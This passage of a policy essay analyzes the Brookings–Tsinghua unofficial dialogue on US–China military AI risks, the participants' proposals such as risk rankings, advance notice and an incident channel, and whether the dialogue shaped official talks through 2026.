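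The list of causes omits at least one case, in which terrorists take over the drone by feeding it a false signal. The cause would be neither a technical failure nor a government's decision, and the distortion would be deliberate. In reply, Sun suggests sorting risks by who starts them, with non-state actors as a separate group, which would cover this case.

### Three rankings that can disagree

Two governments can't negotiate about every possible failure at once, so Sisson offers three ways for them to choose which to discuss first. They can multiply the probability of a crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause one, or start with the systems closest to military use.

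The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show that the methods can disagree.

| System | Chance of causing a crisis within ten years | Civilian deaths if it does | Chance × deaths | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | 20% | 100 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Automated cyber tool | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Missile-warning system | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 8 |

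Probability times seriousness puts the missile-warning system first. Counting scenarios favors the cyber tool, and technical maturity favors the drone, which is ready now.

Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, and the ranking can depend heavily on that estimate. Nobody has the data to tell whether the missile-warning system has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a crisis, but using the lower figure would cut its score from 1,000 to 50 and put the cyber tool first.

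Counting scenarios misses those nobody has imagined. The count also depends on how finely people divide the scenarios, since a drone straying over a border could count once or once for each border. Using maturity requires forecasting how fast the technology will develop, and governments would have to keep updating the forecast. Sisson also says states could combine the methods or give extra weight to harm to civilians, and sees no reason to expect any one method to work better than the others.

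That makes the choice of method political, because a government could favor whichever one ranks the other country's weapons highest. Sisson offers no way to settle such a dispute.

### Kahl on what nobody can inspect

Kahl's reply to Sisson begins with the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI, which would remain even if the two governments agreed on a ranking. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military equipment from civilian equipment. But the same AI software can be used in both military and civilian networks, and an observer can hardly tell whether a drone uses AI. Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem". Inspectors could get around it by looking inside the systems, but that might expose weaknesses to a rival's spies.

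Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, most of which need little inspection. The two countries could draw up a common list of failures and incidents and define Sisson's four kinds of dangerous use. They could exchange documents on how they test military AI, without sharing code. Each could notify the other before exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems and report the safety lessons afterward. They could also agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system does something unintended and how to check that an official message or voice is not an AI fake.

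Other items on Kahl's list are pledges that, by his own reasoning, would be very hard to check. One would require a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign plane. Another would bar both countries from using AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. The first pledge might still be worth having, because a government that had made it could not easily blame a machine for a shooting.

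### Sun on control that exists only on paper

Writers on military AI usually distinguish three levels of human control over a weapon. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. Sun argues that in many systems of the first two kinds, the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, so governments should have to demonstrate that the control is genuine.

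This is a good objection to any agreement that only requires human control, but it faces the problem Kahl raises. An operator's presence in the room proves little, and militaries tend to keep secret any evidence of how long the operator had to decide or how often operators overrule the machine. Neither author proposes a solution.

Sun would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and control and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Some surveillance and logistics systems could eventually run without one. The nuclear rule does not require human approval of each step, because it allows the human to be on the loop rather than in it. But the rule covers much more than the launch decision, so it does not contradict the understanding that Hass and Kahl reported.

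In ranking systems, Sun would start with those near deployment but keep watching immature ones, which may advance suddenly. Sun also wants the major powers to agree on "red lines", military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, but does not name any. Five years after the 2020 essays, the published work still contained no agreed list of forbidden targets or uses.

Kahl and Sun are closest to agreement on advance notice, but Kahl would have countries announce exercises, while Sun wants them to give notice of deployments and report on operations afterward. A navy might well announce an exercise but would be much less willing to say where it had sent its newest drones.

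### Xiao on mistrust, and Sisson's answer

Xiao writes mostly about the relationship between the two countries and says little about weapons. Using a concept from the political scientist John Herz, Xiao describes AI competition as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. Most of the examples are American: export controls, investment screening, technology alliances and talk of "winning the AI race". Xiao presents China's industrial plans as a source of alarm in Washington and does not mention China's own military AI. A full account of the dilemma would have to include how American planners see Chinese weapons.

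Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Kahl's list instead includes steps that two countries could take even if they distrust each other, such as announcing exercises and exchanging documents. The difference is limited, because Xiao also accepts small steps and considers a technical discussion of how to rank risks a good place to start.

Xiao and Sun, two members of the Chinese team, both recommend "red lines" in the same paper but mean different things by the phrase, even after years of comparing terms with the Americans. Sun means military uses of AI that countries must give up. Xiao wants to mark the sensitive areas where the two countries can't cooperate, so that they can work together on everything else.

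In a closing comment, Sisson accepts that the model covers neither technical details nor wider politics. Sisson argues that most writing on the subject is either too technical for decisionmakers or too abstract to act on, and presents the model as a simplified structure for discussion, meant to be useful "when the time is right". Sisson does not choose a ranking method, adopt Kahl's measures or respond to the proposals for red lines.

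The paper consists of a framework by Kahl, an American, and three signed replies, and it makes no joint recommendations. Sun and Xiao praise the model, but their praise does not commit them or the rest of the Chinese team to any measure on Kahl's list.

### What the Chinese team added in 2026

In June 2026, after the two governments agreed to resume official AI talks, Xiao and colleagues published five essays drawing on the dialogue. Sun's essay is more cautious than the earlier reply. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and advises the two countries to build on the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. Dong Ting proposes that governments give each other a few hours to check a suspicious video before responding politically.

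In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026) calls for much more than Sun does, wanting military AI treated as a core security issue on a par with nuclear weapons. Qi examines its effects at three levels. In individual battles, AI speeds up intelligence and targeting. Across a theater of war, it helps commanders combine information from many sources, but events may move too fast for them to control. At the strategic level, it could upset the nuclear balance.

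*Steps* leaves out the argument that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, the stronger side might be tempted to destroy them, and the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. This danger comes from AI that works as intended. Sisson's model starts with a failure or a provocative use, so it does not obviously cover a country frightened by what a rival's surveillance system could do. Keeping humans in charge of the launch decision would not remove the danger, since a frightened human might decide to launch.

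In the CISS collection, Qi adds that pledges not to use nuclear weapons first would help. The version that the website China-US Focus published on 12 June lacks that sentence. China has pledged this since 1964 and the United States never has, so an American reader would recognize it as a Chinese position.

Qi also thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term, because both countries want to use AI to gain an advantage, not just to protect what they have. If so, rebuilding trust, as Xiao wants to do, would not be enough, because each side would have good reason to worry about the other's intentions.

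Qi's most practical idea is a crisis channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it, and whether it is spreading. Each side would fill in a short template covering when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident it is about who caused it, any signs of fakery, and what it has done to contain the incident, leaving questions of blame for later. The proposal adds detail to Kahl's "standardized communication procedures" and would help the country in the fishing-boat example, which has to respond before it knows the cause. But a government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to report a malfunction, and a government that had a real malfunction might not be able to explain it.

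## Whether the dialogue influenced official talks

In September 2026, three months after Qi proposed a crisis channel for AI incidents, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set one up. At least once before, the governments had adopted something similar to an idea the experts had already discussed. Whether the experts influenced these decisions depends on what the governments did and what other reasons they had for doing it.

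### The official record

Official talks on AI began much later than the unofficial ones and have been far less regular.

| Date | Place | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials met once to discuss AI |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi said humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
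| May 2026 | Beijing | Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Officials discussed AI during trade talks |
| 25–26 September 2026 | Washington | The governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

Hass said in the Brookings Institution podcast that Trump and Xi knew in May 2026 that they would meet again in September, so announcing talks committed them to some progress by then. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US–China technology relations, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

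Official talks on AI progressed through the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The subject had moved from diplomats to economic officials. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

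The governments announced the new dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, but they used different names for them. ChinaTechNews quotes both texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text refers to AI, while the White House refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", the name Trump prefers for the same technology. Most writers on AI use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A reader unaware of Trump's preference could think the channel for "SI incidents" covered only those systems and not, say, a faulty drone. The two teams had published their glossaries two years earlier to prevent this kind of confusion.

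It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met since. Both governments had said that the next exchange would take place by the end of November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention that the exchange had taken place. Five days later, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay on the talks still described the exchange as scheduled for November.

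The incident channel also seems unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Brookings advertised a 23 November online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the emergency channel.

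### What carried over to Geneva

The Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 is a useful test of the dialogue's influence because the unofficial teams had been preparing for such a meeting for more than four years. They had met nine times, and Hass and Kahl had published their commentary on "laying the groundwork" for official talks less than six weeks earlier.

Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. In separate accounts afterward, the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. The Biden administration never held a second meeting.

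Hass was no longer in government at the time, and as an organizer of unofficial talks he has some reason to think official ones need more preparation. But the separate accounts and the lack of a second meeting fit his description.

If years of unofficial discussion had reached the officials, it should have helped most with the agenda, because the experts could have told each government what the other wanted to talk about. Perhaps they did, and the officials ignored them or couldn't agree anyway. Nobody has published the advice that the teams gave before the Geneva talks.

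In Geneva, Chinese officials complained about technology restrictions, whereas the dialogue's teams had mostly discussed military AI. None of the dialogue's known agendas list technology restrictions as a main subject, and a group of scholars could not have settled that dispute, so it would be unfair to blame the participants for it. But the mismatch also limits the influence they can claim, because preparing two governments to discuss autonomous weapons helps little if one of them wants to discuss computer chips.

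Hass concluded that diplomats should align their agendas and expectations before the next official talks begin. He thought the most promising subject was AI's ability to make cyberattacks worse, especially attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman also suggested bioterrorism by non-state actors, but doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss something so sensitive.

### What the participants claim

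Nearly all the testimony that the dialogue mattered comes from people who ran it, took part in it or funded it, and their claims differ.

Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funded the work, made the strongest claim for its influence. At the Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025, he said that the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates make this unlikely, because Hass and Kahl had reported the experts' understanding on nuclear weapons four months before the glossaries came out. Forrest did not explain how a glossary could have led to the two presidents' statement.

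Kahl was more careful. After mentioning the experts' agreement, he told the same audience that the teams were "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had since endorsed the principle. He did not say that the presidents got it from the experts, though a listener could easily conclude that they had. Chris Meserole had hoped that norms would begin between the two countries and spread to other countries, but he said only that there was "some evidence" for that theory.

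In the 2026 podcast, Hass said that he had met skepticism about Track II both inside government and after leaving it. In response, Edelman mostly explained how such talks can help in principle. He compared them to the UN's groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity, which he took part in for years. Those experts try to anticipate where policy is going and describe what countries might agree on. Governments then use some of the results or walk away. Edelman conceded that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks, but he hoped it could contribute better ideas. Neither he nor Hass named an idea from this dialogue that a government had picked up.

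The lack of evidence that the dialogue influenced official talks is partly a result of the arrangement. If governments can deny any connection with an idea, outsiders will have trouble proving one later. Neither the missing evidence nor the deniability shows whether the dialogue succeeded.

Xiao Qian described a slower kind of influence, telling the webinar that scholars should research military AI before the governments are ready to discuss it directly, which they might not be yet. The Chinese side draws on between twenty and thirty experts. Many of them don't attend every session, but they hold their own meetings between rounds. A government that suddenly needs advice on military AI may well turn to such a group, whose members will have heard the American arguments many times. This seems the most plausible route to influence, although it would leave few traces in an official statement.

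Xiao also said that political tension had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". Organizers have little reason to understate their achievements, so this admission deserves more weight than the praise.

### The nuclear statement

The participants' best case for having influenced official talks is the Lima meeting of 16 November 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. Hass and Kahl had reported much the same understanding among the experts seven months earlier.

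The experts put the idea forward before the presidents did, but that does not show that the presidents got it from them. Both could have taken it from another source, most obviously the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl's office at the Pentagon produced the review before he took over the American team, so the dialogue may have gotten the principle from the US government.

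American officials were also pressing the point themselves. In early May 2024, before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. In November 2023, days before the Woodside summit, the *South China Morning Post* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi were about to promise limits on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such promise, but the report suggests that the two governments were discussing one five months before Hass and Kahl published their commentary.

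Washington already held this position, so any influence the dialogue had would have been on Beijing's decision to accept it. A Chinese official might have learned from the teams' summaries that the Americans were serious about the principle and that accepting it would not lead to inspections. But Beijing had other reasons to agree. China's leaders keep tight control over their nuclear weapons and were unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use them, so the promise required little of them, and nobody proposed to verify it.

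No official of either government is known to have credited this dialogue with the Lima statement. Kahl was no longer an official when he linked the two, and the Chinese organizers did not claim credit in their Dubai readout.

Chinese and Western experts also met through other unofficial channels. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that American AI companies had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua, in Geneva in 2023. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines for advanced AI. Both dealt mainly with the safety of advanced AI, so they are less likely than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to explain the nuclear statement. But they make it harder to credit that dialogue with getting the governments to talk about AI at all.

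The dialogue may have made it easier for Beijing to agree. But if it had never taken place, the United States would still have had its policy and asked China to adopt it. Showing that the dialogue made a difference would take more specific evidence, such as a Chinese official's recollection of using one of the summaries, or wording that appeared only in the experts' papers before Lima.

### The agenda for the new talks

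The plans for the new official talks resemble the dialogue's recent work more closely than the Geneva meeting did. After the September agreement, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the two governments first define what counts as a major risk and what AI model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do if a country failed to report one.

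The unofficial teams had discussed risk tiers and loss of control in Dubai a year earlier. Their two definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether a mistake that an operator catches in time counts, so a reporting rule would also have to settle whether governments must report such mistakes.

The people involved had at least some contact. The article's interviewees included core participants in US–China Track II dialogue, though it does not name them or their dialogue. It also cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the September talks had been short of time and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

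Again, there are simpler explanations than the dialogue's influence. Anyone setting up an incident channel has to decide what counts as an incident. The idea of a direct line for emergencies goes back at least to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. ChinaTechNews noted that the September announcement came after prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI regulation, so the two governments had reasons of their own to act.

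Qi's incident template could be a better test of the dialogue's influence than the nuclear statement, because it is more detailed. If the governments adopt a form with the same fields, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. So far they have not published one.

### What outsiders say

There are few independent assessments of this dialogue. Most outside commentary is about official talks, or about whether the two countries should talk at all, and readers can easily mistake approval of either for approval of the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings.

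*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the views of former officials who thought that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That supports holding official talks, though years of meetings between experts might provide some of the same insight with fewer resources. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams clearly have that habit, but the people who need it in an emergency are the officials handling it, who had held only one meeting dedicated to AI before 2026.

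Lim and Kok found similar hope and doubt about the alert system. Experts thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses in areas such as cybersecurity and agree in advance on how to communicate in a crisis. The obstacles were mistrust and competition, including American accusations that China had stolen AI technology. These also limit what an unofficial dialogue can achieve, since experts can draw up a good procedure but can't make either government trust the other's messages.

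A more direct objection to the dialogue is that its Chinese members may not be free to say much. The 2025 webinar gives a little evidence on this. The Chinese panelists spoke openly about artificial general intelligence, although Lu Chuanying stressed that his view was personal, but they were more guarded about the military. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differ, Schneider joked about the silence and answered for the American side, and no Chinese panelist replied. When asked later about an arms race, Lu said China was worried about one and was restraining itself.

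What experts say in a public webinar is a poor guide to what they say in a closed meeting, and the other American on the panel did not answer the journalist's question either. Schneider began by saying that nobody there could speak for either military. Still, if the Chinese experts are nearly as careful in private, American officials would learn more from the dialogue about how Beijing wants others to see its military AI than about the systems themselves. That could still help a negotiator, who has to know the official position before trying to change it.
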